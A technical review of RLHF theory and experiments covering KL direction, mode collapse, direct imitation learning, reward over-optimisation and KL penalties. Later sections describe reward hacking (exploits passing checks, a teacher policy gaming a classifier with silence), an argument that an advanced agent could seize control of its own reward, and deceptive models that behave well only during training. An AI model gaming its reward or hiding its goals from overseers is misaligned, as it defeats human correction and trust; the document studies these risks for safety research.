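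### Mass-covering and mode-seeking

According to Xiao and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning uses forward KL, which is mass-covering (or mode-covering), so it gives too much probability to rare responses. RLHF concentrates on a few high-reward responses because it uses reverse KL, which is mode-seeking.

Suppose an expert greets people with "good morning" 49% of the time, "buenos días" 49% of the time, and a mix of the two languages the remaining 2%. A very limited model has to choose each word independently of the other. The policy that minimizes forward KL picks each word from either language with equal probability, so half of its greetings mix the languages. The policy that minimizes reverse KL mostly uses one language. It might output "good morning" 95% of the time, a mix 5% of the time, and "buenos días" almost never.

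A model that takes the first word into account when choosing the second can copy the expert exactly. Both divergences are then zero, so it makes no difference which one is minimized. GX-Chen and colleagues show the same thing with a two-peaked target. When they fitted a single bell curve to it, minimizing reverse KL placed the curve on one peak, while minimizing forward KL spread it across both. Minimizing either divergence recovered both peaks when they fitted a separate probability to each value.

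Language models choose each token based on the earlier ones, so they resemble the flexible model more than the limited one. They still don't match their targets exactly, and the direction of KL may affect how they differ from them. One could measure that effect by training two copies of a model towards the same target, one with each direction of KL. Xiao and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

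### Where mode collapse comes from

In mode collapse, a model produces only one or a few of the good responses it could give. GX-Chen and colleagues trace this to the target defined by the reward, the reference and β. If that target has a single peak, a perfectly trained model will also have a single peak.

In the three-response example, RLHF at β = 0.1 gives A almost all the probability. A flexible model that clones the chosen responses gives A just under half, whichever divergence it minimises.

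Minimising forward KL can also lead to collapse if the target is narrow. Suppose developers repeatedly draw ten responses from the uniform reference, keep the one with the highest reward each time, and fine-tune the model on the responses they kept. This is ordinary behaviour cloning, and it gives A a probability of 98%. GX-Chen and colleagues similarly interpret methods that fine-tune on high-reward samples, such as STaR and RAFT, as approximately minimising forward KL to a high-reward target.

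They tested their account in a simulation with two good regions, one with a reward of 0.75 that was fairly common under the reference and one with a reward of 1 that was rarer. They predicted from the rewards and reference probabilities alone that the trained policy would switch its preference at β ≈ 0.132. The trained policy favoured the common region at β = 0.15 and the rarer one at β = 0.10.

If two responses have equal rewards, no value of β changes their relative probability. Equal rewards are common in training on mathematics, where every correct answer scores 1. If the reference model writes an unusual correct proof a fifteenth as often as the standard one, the model will still do so after ideal training.

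Replacing the usual penalty with a forward one, KL(π_ref‖π), does not prevent collapse either. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is then

β·π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, this gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.956, 0.029 and 0.015. The tail is much heavier than under the usual penalty, so the common intuition about forward KL is partly right, but A still dominates.

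To obtain a more varied target, they change the reward in a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). Developers set a threshold for a good response and choose as an anchor z the good response that the reference finds most likely. Each good response y then gets the reward

r(z) + β·[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

Substituting this into the tilted-policy formula cancels the reference probability of y, so all good responses become equally likely. For example, suppose the reference model produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and A and B count as good. At β = 0.1, ordinary RLHF produces A almost every time, whereas MARA produces A and B half the time each and C about twice in 100,000 responses. GX-Chen and colleagues report better quality and diversity for language models and models that generate molecules. However, the method ignores any difference in quality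 above the threshold.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward itself. Its abstract describes the usual explanation, that regularisation is weak or exploration insufficient, as incomplete. On this view, the KL penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse, and developers have to tune it carefully. The argument is compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' account, because lowering β gives average reward more relative weight in the objective.

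To make reinforcement learning produce more diverse outcomes, the paper divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. If training treats that probability as a constant when computing the gradient, and there is no KL penalty, the update is the same as for behaviour cloning on a target where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. The method then minimises forward KL.

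By contrast, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives positive probability to every action the reference can take. The premise is correct, but a positive probability can be too small to matter, as it is for B and C in the three-response example at β = 0.1.

### Direct imitation learning

Direct imitation learning (DIL) starts from the objective that Xiao and colleagues believe RLHF pursues:

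minimise over π: KL(π‖π_chosen)

Nobody can evaluate this directly, because the probability of a response under π_chosen is unknown. Subtracting log π_ref(y|x) from both logarithms in the divergence turns the problem into

maximise over π: E[log ρ(y)] − KL(π‖π_ref), with ρ(y) = π_chosen(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)

This has the form of RLHF at β = 1, with log ρ as the reward. The remaining task is to estimate the density ratio ρ. DIL's default method, least-squares importance fitting (LSIF), looks for a function g that minimises the average squared error ½·E[(g − ρ)²] over reference samples. Expanding the square and dropping the part without g leaves

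½·E_ref[g(y)²] − E_chosen[g(y)]

where the averages run over reference responses and chosen responses. Both can be estimated from samples without knowing ρ.

The optimal policy for the reward log ρ is π_ref·ρ, which equals π_chosen. It already adds up to one, so it needs no partition function. Xiao and colleagues call this self-normalisation and use it to merge the two stages, much as DPO does. They replace g with π/π_ref and use the rejected response as the reference sample, which gives the loss

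E[½·(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))² − π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)]

It has no β to tune and requires no sampling from the policy during training.

The final loss is no longer a reverse KL. If the second response really came from the reference, the loss would equal

½·Σ [π(y|x) − π_chosen(y|x)]² / π_ref(y|x)

plus a constant. This weighted squared distance has the same minimum as the reverse KL but penalises errors differently, so using it does not make a limited model mode-seeking.

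Another variant of DIL, which uses an unnormalised KL divergence (UKL), has the loss

−E_chosen[log(π/π_ref)] + E_ref[π/π_ref]

With real reference samples, the last average is the sum of π over all responses, which is 1 for every policy. The remaining objective is supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes a forward KL divergence. Any systematic difference between this variant and fine-tuning on the chosen responses must therefore come from the rejected responses, not from the direction of the divergence.

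### Rejected responses in place of reference samples

With rejected responses as the reference samples, the unconstrained LSIF loss fits the ratio π_chosen/π_rejected. In the three-response example, this ratio is about 2.53 for A, 1 for B and 0.40 for C. Multiplying each ratio by the reference probability of one third gives 0.84, 0.33 and 0.13. These add up to 1.31 rather than 1, so the estimated policy is not self-normalised and no language model can represent it.

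A real language model has to keep its probabilities summing to one, so it minimises the loss under that constraint. The result then depends on the form of the loss. The table includes UKL and a third variant, based on binary cross-entropy (BCE):

| Loss and source of the second response | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three, reference samples | 0.478 | 0.333 | 0.189 |
| LSIF, rejected responses | 0.686 | 0.244 | 0.070 |
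| UKL, rejected responses | 0.611 | 0.274 | 0.115 |
| BCE, rejected responses | 0.591 | 0.287 | 0.122 |

Minimizing any of the three losses trains the model to imitate the chosen responses if the losses use reference samples. If they use rejected responses instead, each loss has a different optimum, and none of these optima imitates the chosen responses. The default version's optimum happens to be close to that of RLHF at β = 1, which gives probabilities of 0.692, 0.231 and 0.077. An algorithm designed for imitation can therefore perform like RLHF because the rejected responses move its optimum away from imitation.

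Xiao and colleagues also average log-probabilities over the tokens of a response, to stop length from biasing the comparison. If they do this for both policies, the ratio for a 100-token response becomes the hundredth root of the ratio in the theory. Averaging may well help training, but it removes another link between the loss and π_chosen.

### DIL's results

Xiao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. They compared DIL with DPO and with other methods that train directly on preference data. These are the scores on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics:

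| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 28.13 | 46.32 |
| DPO | 21.76 | 38.67 |
| SimPO | 22.21 | 31.54 |
| CPO | 33.06 | 46.93 |
| SLiC | 33.74 | 48.82 |
| KTO | 36.58 | 38.99 |
| DIL | 32.19 | 48.98 |

DIL avoids the large drops in score that DPO and SimPO show on this test. But three other methods score higher than DIL with Mistral, and with Llama DIL leads SLiC by 0.16 points, about two of the test's 1,319 problems. Overall, though, DIL has the highest score on all six benchmarks with Llama and on four of the six with Mistral.

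Xiao and colleagues attribute the gains to dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption and to keeping the chosen responses likely. During training on Mistral, the probability of the chosen responses fell least with DIL, while DPO and SimPO made both chosen and rejected responses much less likely. But in their theory, they also class DPO as imitation of π_chosen, with a different way of estimating the density ratio. If that classification is right, two methods with the same target differ by more than 10 points on GSM8K with either model, so we can predict little about a method's result from its target.

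UltraFeedback also differs from the data in the theory, because its responses did not come from the reference policy and no person compared them. Several other models wrote the four answers to each prompt, and GPT-4 scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response, and a random one of the other three became the rejected response.

Xiao and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on human preference data for summaries of Reddit posts and for dialogues from Anthropic, and used GPT-4 to judge the outputs. DIL's summaries beat those of the SFT model 75.47% of the time, compared with 71.22% for DPO. On the dialogues, the win rates were 73.32% for DIL and 69.32% for DPO.

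The dialogue result is hard to reconcile with the imitation claim. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses, so it already imitated them. If it had imitated them perfectly, π_chosen/π_ref would have been 1 for every response and exact DIL would have changed nothing. DIL's answers also beat the chosen responses 65.02% of the time, whereas a perfect imitator would win half the time. Sampling settings or the judge's preferences could explain part of the excess, but the loss itself is also a reason to expect it.

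None of these experiments includes two-stage RLHF. They show that DIL is a competitive way to train on comparisons, but they don't test whether RLHF imitates the chosen responses.

### When two-stage RLHF equals maximum likelihood

A related equivalence does hold exactly. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* why anyone should train a reward model before training a policy. A reward model cannot contain any information about annotators that wasn't already in the comparisons and the starting model, and the policy's own samples add none. Training the policy directly should therefore lose nothing.

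They first define a reward that a language model can express, the sum of the log-probabilities it gives to the tokens of a response. Suppose that the reward models can express exactly the same rewards as the policies can in this way. Fitting a reward to the comparisons then gives r = log π̂, where π̂ is the policy obtained by fitting the same Bradley–Terry loss directly. In the second stage, with an entropy bonus of weight 1, the optimal policy is proportional to exp(r). That policy is π̂, so training through a reward model has the same optimum as direct training.

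The corresponding result with a KL penalty at β = 1 is that two-stage RLHF equals DPO. It also requires the policy family to contain the unrestricted optima of both DPO and the loss without a reference. Both results hold with finite data because the two procedures fit the same set of comparisons.

The likelihood here is the probability of the annotators' choices between given responses, whereas supervised fine-tuning maximises the probability of the chosen responses themselves. The first version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* wrote the data term as if it concerned the responses themselves, but a later version, submitted to ICLR 2026, writes it for ordered pairs. The equivalence is therefore between RLHF and direct training on comparisons, and it does not support the claim that RLHF and supervised fine-tuning share an optimum.

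The first version also shows that self-play fine-tuning on demonstrations with a linear loss has, on average, the same gradient as supervised fine-tuning. The term for the model's own samples averages to zero because the model's probabilities always sum to 1. The UKL version of DIL reduces to supervised fine-tuning for the same reason when it has real reference samples.

### Online and offline training on the same comparisons

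Swamy and colleagues then tested the theory by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They compared offline DPO, which uses the recorded comparisons, with online DPO, which uses new summaries ranked by a reward model. The reward model had the same size and starting point as the policy and was trained on the same recorded comparisons. For each prompt, the starting policy generated 25 summaries, and the ones the reward model ranked best and worst formed a new pair. Both methods used the DPO loss with the same settings, so they differed mainly in their training data.

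GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones on 600 posts, and the figures are averages over three runs:

| Training | Win rate, Pythia-1.4B | Win rate, Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

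Online training from the SFT model beat one pass of offline DPO by about 6 points at both model sizes. For the smaller model, online training after offline DPO also beat a second offline pass by 7 points. Online and offline training use the same loss, so the direction of KL in the loss cannot explain the gaps.

Swamy and colleagues argue that a model's own samples add no new human judgement, because their labels come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons. They disagree with researchers who consider these samples valuable in themselves. If more samples simply made the policy easier to optimise, adding prompts should help, but nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the win rates only from 56.1% to 56.6% and from 60.8% to 61.2%.

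Another explanation is that offline methods cannot control the KL penalty on responses missing from the data. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but note that both methods used the same regulariser here. They also cite earlier work in which adding an explicit reverse-KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap.

They next checked whether reward models simply benefit more from varied data. The original comparisons came from many policies, so they built a narrower dataset from pairs that the SFT model generated and GPT-4o judged. Offline DPO reached 56.8%, online training from the SFT model 58.8%, and online training after offline DPO 65.2%. The 2-point difference between the first two is small, as expected when both methods train on samples from the same policy. The larger gain from online training after offline DPO is less conclusive, because that model had an extra round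 of training and the experiment did not include a second offline pass.

Reward models predicted held-out choices better than policies trained on the same comparisons. For the 1.4B model, the validation likelihood was 0.593 for an ordinary reward model, 0.567 for a policy used as a reward without a reference model, and 0.526 for DPO. The ranking was the same for the 2.8B model. This difference helps explain why online training works, but it doesn't explain why one network learns the annotators' preferences better than another of nearly identical design.

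### Why judging may be easier to learn than writing

The traditional answer is that a reward is simpler than a policy. In 2024, before these experiments, Nika, Mandal and colleagues, in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, worked out what this implies for RLHF and DPO. They assume that rewards are linear in d_R features and that the logarithms of the policies' probabilities are linear in d_P features, apart from normalisation. With n comparisons and exact optimisation, the loss of true reward from learning errors is roughly

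√(d_R/n) for RLHF, and d_P/(β·n) for DPO

leaving out constants, logarithms and how well the data cover the features. Both methods also lose some reward because of the KL penalty itself.

With 100 reward features, 10,000 policy features (d_P), a million comparisons (n) and β = 0.1, the error term is 0.01 for RLHF and 0.1 for DPO. If β stays fixed, DPO's error shrinks faster than RLHF's as data accumulate, and the two terms become equal at 100 million comparisons. If developers instead lower β in proportion to √(d_P/n), DPO's error falls only as √(d_P/n), and the method with fewer features to learn has the advantage.

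The result reverses if the reward model cannot represent the true reward. RLHF then has an error that no amount of data removes, while in Nika and colleagues' analysis, lowering β as the dataset grows can drive DPO's corresponding error to zero. So theory favours reward learning only when the true reward is simpler than the policy and the reward model can represent it.

A reward model is often as large as the policy, so its size gives it no advantage. Swamy and colleagues argue that the relevant difference is in what the networks have to learn. Deep networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to represent both. If a simple function can judge summaries, the reward model will learn it from relatively few examples.

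A policy has a harder task because it writes one token at a time. Its score for each possible next token has to reflect every way the text could continue. To check whether two lines of a poem rhyme, a reader only has to look at their last words, but the writer has to choose the earlier words so that a rhyme is still possible. DPO uses the policy's own probabilities as the reward, so it has to learn these forward-looking scores directly from the comparisons.

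On this account, two-stage RLHF considers only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF then equals maximum likelihood within that smaller set, provided the policy model can represent those policies. The restriction helps because choosing among fewer policies takes fewer comparisons.

Their evidence that judging is simpler comes from choosing the best of several summaries. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose about as well as models of the same size, and larger ones were hardly better. A larger policy, however, produced better summaries.

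They also tested two tasks where the gap should disappear. The first was writing two-word summaries, which leave little to plan, so writing one should be about as simple as judging it. Offline DPO reached a win rate of 21.9%, and a further round of online DPO raised it only to 23.2%. The second task scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which counts how many words of a hidden reference summary appear in order in the model's own. Judging a summary this way requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it, so writing should be no harder than judging. Offline DPO scored 0.354, online DPO 0.352 and a second pass of offline DPO 0.358.

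Both results fit the explanation, though the ROUGE-L result also has a simpler one. A reward model that never sees the hidden summary cannot predict the score well, and training on a poor reward would not help even if judging were easier in principle. The two-word test avoids this problem but changes both the output length and the source of the labels at once. Under the theory, the gap should also be larger for long conversations and for agents that carry out many steps, and Swamy and colleagues suggest testing both. Their experiments use models of at most 6.9 billion parameters and compare two versions of DPO, so they do not measure how much PPO-based RLHF would outperform supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

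## Can RLHF go beyond the behaviour it learns from?

RLHF can go beyond the responses it learns from, because the learned reward also scores responses that nobody compared. The model can outperform everything in its data if those scores are right, but training pushes it towards bad responses that score well if they are wrong. The classification therefore matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. An imitator should stay near its expert in both ability and risk, whereas a reward maximiser has no such limit on either. As before, calculations and arguments without a citation are original.

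### Tasks that people can judge but not demonstrate

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. They also wanted non-experts to be able to teach the agent.

Christiano and colleagues taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips. A person watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. The system used the Bradley–Terry model to fit a reward function to these choices, adding up the reward over each clip. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning trained the robot on the current reward function, and the robot's latest attempts supplied new clips. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, Hopper could flip, land upright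 and repeat. Christiano and colleagues gave this feedback themselves, so the backflip doesn't show that non-experts could have taught it. For most of their standard benchmark tasks, though, contractors provided the comparisons.

When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the start of training, instead of continuing to collect them on new clips, the learned reward captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, one such agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long rallies.

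Whether people can demonstrate a task also depends on what counts as a demonstration. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) taught Hopper to backflip from human ratings and one video, which showed the movement but not the motor commands that produce it.

RLHF was therefore not intended as imitation, but its gains in language models may still come largely from correcting the errors that imitation causes. A fine-tuned model builds on text it has already written, so, like the cloned driver, it can drift into contexts unlike any in its training data. In the worst case, errors grow with the square of the text's length. RLHF trains the model on its own outputs, with feedback on them, and this kind of training can make errors grow only in proportion to length.

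It is unclear how much RLHF gains from training on the model's own outputs, because language models recover from mistakes more easily than a driving model trained to copy a human. One could measure this gain by comparing RLHF with adversarial imitation, which also trains on the model's own outputs but aims only to match the demonstrator. Any remaining advantage of RLHF would have to come from the information in the human preference comparisons.

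### Surpassing the demonstrator

Experiments with Atari video games show that rankings can take a learner well past its data. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, recorded 12 games by an agent at successive stages of its training and ranked them by score. They fitted a reward to pairs of excerpts with the Bradley–Terry loss, then trained a new agent on that reward alone. It beat the best recording in seven of eight games. These are the scores for five of them, with GAIL, the adversarial imitation method, for comparison:

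| Game | Best recording | Agent trained on rankings | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |

The agents' scores are the best average from three training runs, so a typical run would do somewhat worse. Crowdworkers also ranked the recordings, and their rankings matched the order of the true scores for 63% to 88% of pairs. Agents trained on these rankings still beat the best recording in five games.

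Brown and colleagues explain that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrator is nearly optimal, which keeps the learner near the demonstrator's level. A reward fitted to rankings has to reflect what makes one attempt better than another, so it may give still higher scores to attempts better than any in the data.

But this extrapolation can fail. The agent scored nothing in Hero, and the learned reward for Pong favoured long games without a decisive result. In Q*bert, the learned reward tracked the true score poorly, yet the agent found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge. None of the recordings showed this trick. If it had lowered the true score, it would have counted as exploiting an error in the learned reward.

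*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) ranks demonstrations by injecting noise, so nobody has to compare them. As its title shows, some researchers use "imitation learning" for methods designed to beat the demonstrator. Matching the expert's distribution therefore limits a model's ability, whether or not the method is called imitation learning.

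### How a rare response takes over

One round of imitating the chosen responses can at most double a response's probability, but RLHF with a small β has no such limit. Suppose we add a fourth response, D, to the three-response example. The reference policy writes D once in a thousand times and otherwise writes A, B and C equally often. D appears in none of the comparisons, but the reward model gives it an exp(reward) of 27, three times that of A.

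| Policy | Probability of D |
|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1% |
| One round of imitating chosen responses | at most 0.2% |
| RLHF at β = 1 | 0.6% |
| RLHF at β = 0.2 | 42% |
| RLHF at β = 0.1 | 99.4% |

RLHF at β = 0.1 produces the same policy whether or not the reward model is right about D, because training uses only the estimated reward. That policy almost always gives a better answer than any in the comparisons if the reward model is right, and almost always gives a bad one if it is wrong.

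Repeated imitation can also make D common. If annotators preferred D to everything else, ten rounds of cloning the winners would raise its probability to 64%, and twelve rounds to 98%. But D spreads this way only by winning comparisons that people make, whereas optimising a fixed reward with a small β can make D dominant without anyone having judged it.

### Reward over-optimisation

Reward over-optimisation occurs when a policy's score on the learned reward keeps rising but its true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, from which they trained smaller reward models. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the scores the gold model gave those policies.

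Let d be the square root of KL(π‖π_ref), where π_ref is the starting policy. The gold score, measured from zero at the start, followed these curves:

best-of-n sampling: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. According to these formulas, best-of-n sampling loses its entire gain when the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning loses its gain at about 7.4 times.

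Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training, but their gold scores peaked at about the same divergence. In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend heavily on training settings. Their gold model leaves out the mistakes of human annotators, who may prefer answers that only look right.

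Random errors in the reward would slow the improvement but not normally reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra text no longer helps.

Dropping the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Correcting for length did not remove the decline in win rates.

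Researchers disagree about how useful the KL penalty is. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) argues that it reduces reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in the reward, but is too restrictive, and proposes a penalty based on the reward model's internal representation of responses. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a model trained with a penalty still optimises the same faulty reward, only over fewer policies, and proposes correcting the reward instead.

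A penalty can preserve exploits. If a correct solution and an exploit both pass an automatic check, they get the same reward, so the tilted policy keeps them in the reference's proportions. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a case where training without a penalty made such exploits rarer than in the base model. Raising β to 0.3 removed this benefit, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

How the policy reaches an optimum also matters. In theory, moving the reference to the latest policy after each round is equivalent to lowering β on a matching schedule, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that moving the reference worked better in RLHF. Its explanation is that the penalty then keeps the policy near the region where the reward proved reliable in the previous round. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,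 a 2026 statistical review with the same title as the textbook, still lists the conditions for safely optimising a learned reward as an open problem.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if large errors in the reward are common enough. It models the learned reward as true utility plus an error. The penalty can fail when this error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of it exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. A policy can then behave like the reference nearly always but very occasionally write a response with an enormous error. Its average reward rises a lot while its KL divergence from the reference stays small, but its responses are no better on average.

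To see why, suppose a policy writes responses with an error above t with probability 10/t, which raises the average reward by at least 10. The cost depends on how often the reference writes such responses:

| t | Probability under the policy | KL cost if the reference's probability is 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL cost if it is e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
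| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain with almost no penalty by making the errors rarer and larger, but the penalty stays near 10 with the light tail.

A heavy-tailed reward also means that the tilted policy RLHF supposedly imitates doesn't exist, because Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference, is infinite for every β. Real models have a maximum response length, which keeps Z finite, but a few extreme responses could still dominate it.

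The paper's tests of two open reward models found mostly light tails. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the rewards of the Starling 7B reward model looked roughly normal. A search for high-reward text found none whose reward would outweigh the KL penalty, as the failure requires. Using the best text 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13. But the search covered only a tiny part of all possible texts, and other reward models may have heavier tails. A bounded reward, such as IPO's, rules out this particular failure.

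If utility has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, lowering β raises the true utility without limit. But in practice errors probably depend on quality, and then light tails do not guarantee that quality improves. Suppose the reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores can then go mostly to mediocre responses whose errors happen to raise their scores. The paper suggests that this kind of dependence may explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality decline even though open reward models seem to have light tails.

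### A KL penalty towards an imperfect imitator

The reference policy only approximates the people it imitates, so a policy that stays close to it may not stay close to them. Suppose careful people never take a certain action, but a model trained on their behaviour takes it 1% of the time. A policy that matches the model has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the people. Cloning doesn't prevent this, because it minimises the forward KL from people to model, which here is only 0.01.

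*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) extends this argument to new situations. It assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and gives simpler ones more weight. One such explanation is that people behave normally until some unprecedented event and then do whatever maximises the reward. Until the event happens, this predicts the same behaviour as the explanation that people always behave normally, so no amount of past data can rule it out. The imitator must therefore give some probability to people maximising the reward after the event, and reinforcement learning can amplify that probability.

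Switching to the strange behaviour can add only a limited amount of KL divergence. The limit depends on the length of the computer code needed to describe the switch, not directly on how much training data the imitator has seen. With more data, fewer simple events are unprecedented, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this raises the safe KL threshold extremely slowly. They conclude that allowing only a moderate KL divergence might not prevent an advanced agent from taking control of its own reward.

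They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral played a student, and a policy built on it played a teacher, who earned reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as positive. They limited the teacher's total KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms) over a conversation of 256 tokens. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 each time.

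Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because once both sides had been silent for a while, Mixtral itself predicted more silence. A KL divergence of 10 nats is enough to switch fully to any behaviour the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Averaged over 256 tokens, that is only 0.04 nats per token, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total KL divergence. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons.

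This experiment doesn't confirm the theorem. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, and the reward came from a crude classifier rather than from human comparisons. Annotators comparing new conversations during training would probably have penalised the silence. This is less reassuring if one bad action could cause serious harm before anyone corrects the reward.

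Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. If three plausible explanations of people's behaviour give an action probabilities of 5%, 1% and 0%, an ordinary imitator averages them, while the pessimistic one uses the lowest, 0%. It assigns the remaining probability to requesting help from a person. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, any policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the people being imitated. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models, and staying this close to people could prevent a model from far exceeding them.

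### RLHF as conditioning a predictor

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers a more reassuring view, which it names the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, RLHF turns a pretrained model into a predictor of text that meets some condition, such as being helpful, rather than into an agent with goals of its own. The paper calls the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain" and warns that if it is false, we have no reason to expect RLHF to avoid producing deceptive models.

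As a statement about the optimal policy, the hypothesis is true almost by definition. Suppose the reward has a maximum, r_max. Draw responses from the reference and accept each with probability

exp((r(x, y) − r_max)/β)

The accepted responses follow the tilted policy exactly. In the original three-response example at β = 1, this means accepting every A, a third of the Bs and a ninth of the Cs. Every tilted policy with a bounded reward is therefore the reference policy conditioned on acceptance, whether the reward measures honesty or counts the letter "e". The hypothesis is a substantive claim only about how the trained network works and what it does in situations training did not cover.

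Conditioning also doesn't make a model safe by itself, because the condition is that the text would score well, and text can score well without being good. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that if errors in the reward are independent of quality and sufficiently heavy-tailed, keeping only responses above a reward threshold ends up leaving average quality no better than before as the threshold keeps rising. The silent teacher also fits the hypothesis, because the base model already gave silence some probability. The hypothesis would rule out a model that pursues a goal of its own across situations.

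One way to test whether a trained model acts as a conditioned predictor is to compare it with filtered samples from its reference model. If it does, log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] should rise linearly with the reward, with slope 1/β. Gao and colleagues' results give some indirect evidence against a close match with this tilted policy. The tilted policy gets the highest possible reward for its KL, but reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling. However, most of their runs had no KL penalty, so they were not optimizing for a tilted policy.

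Even if the filtered samples matched the model's answers on training prompts, the model could still be an agent that behaves well during training. A more informative test would fix the acceptance rule in advance and use it to predict the model's behaviour on unfamiliar prompts, including some that suggest nobody is checking the answer. If the model pursued the same outcome across these prompts and the filtered samples did not, that would favour the agent interpretation. If the model and the samples behaved alike, that would support the conditioning hypothesis, even if the behaviour was deceptive, because human text contains many deceptive characters for a predictor to imitate.
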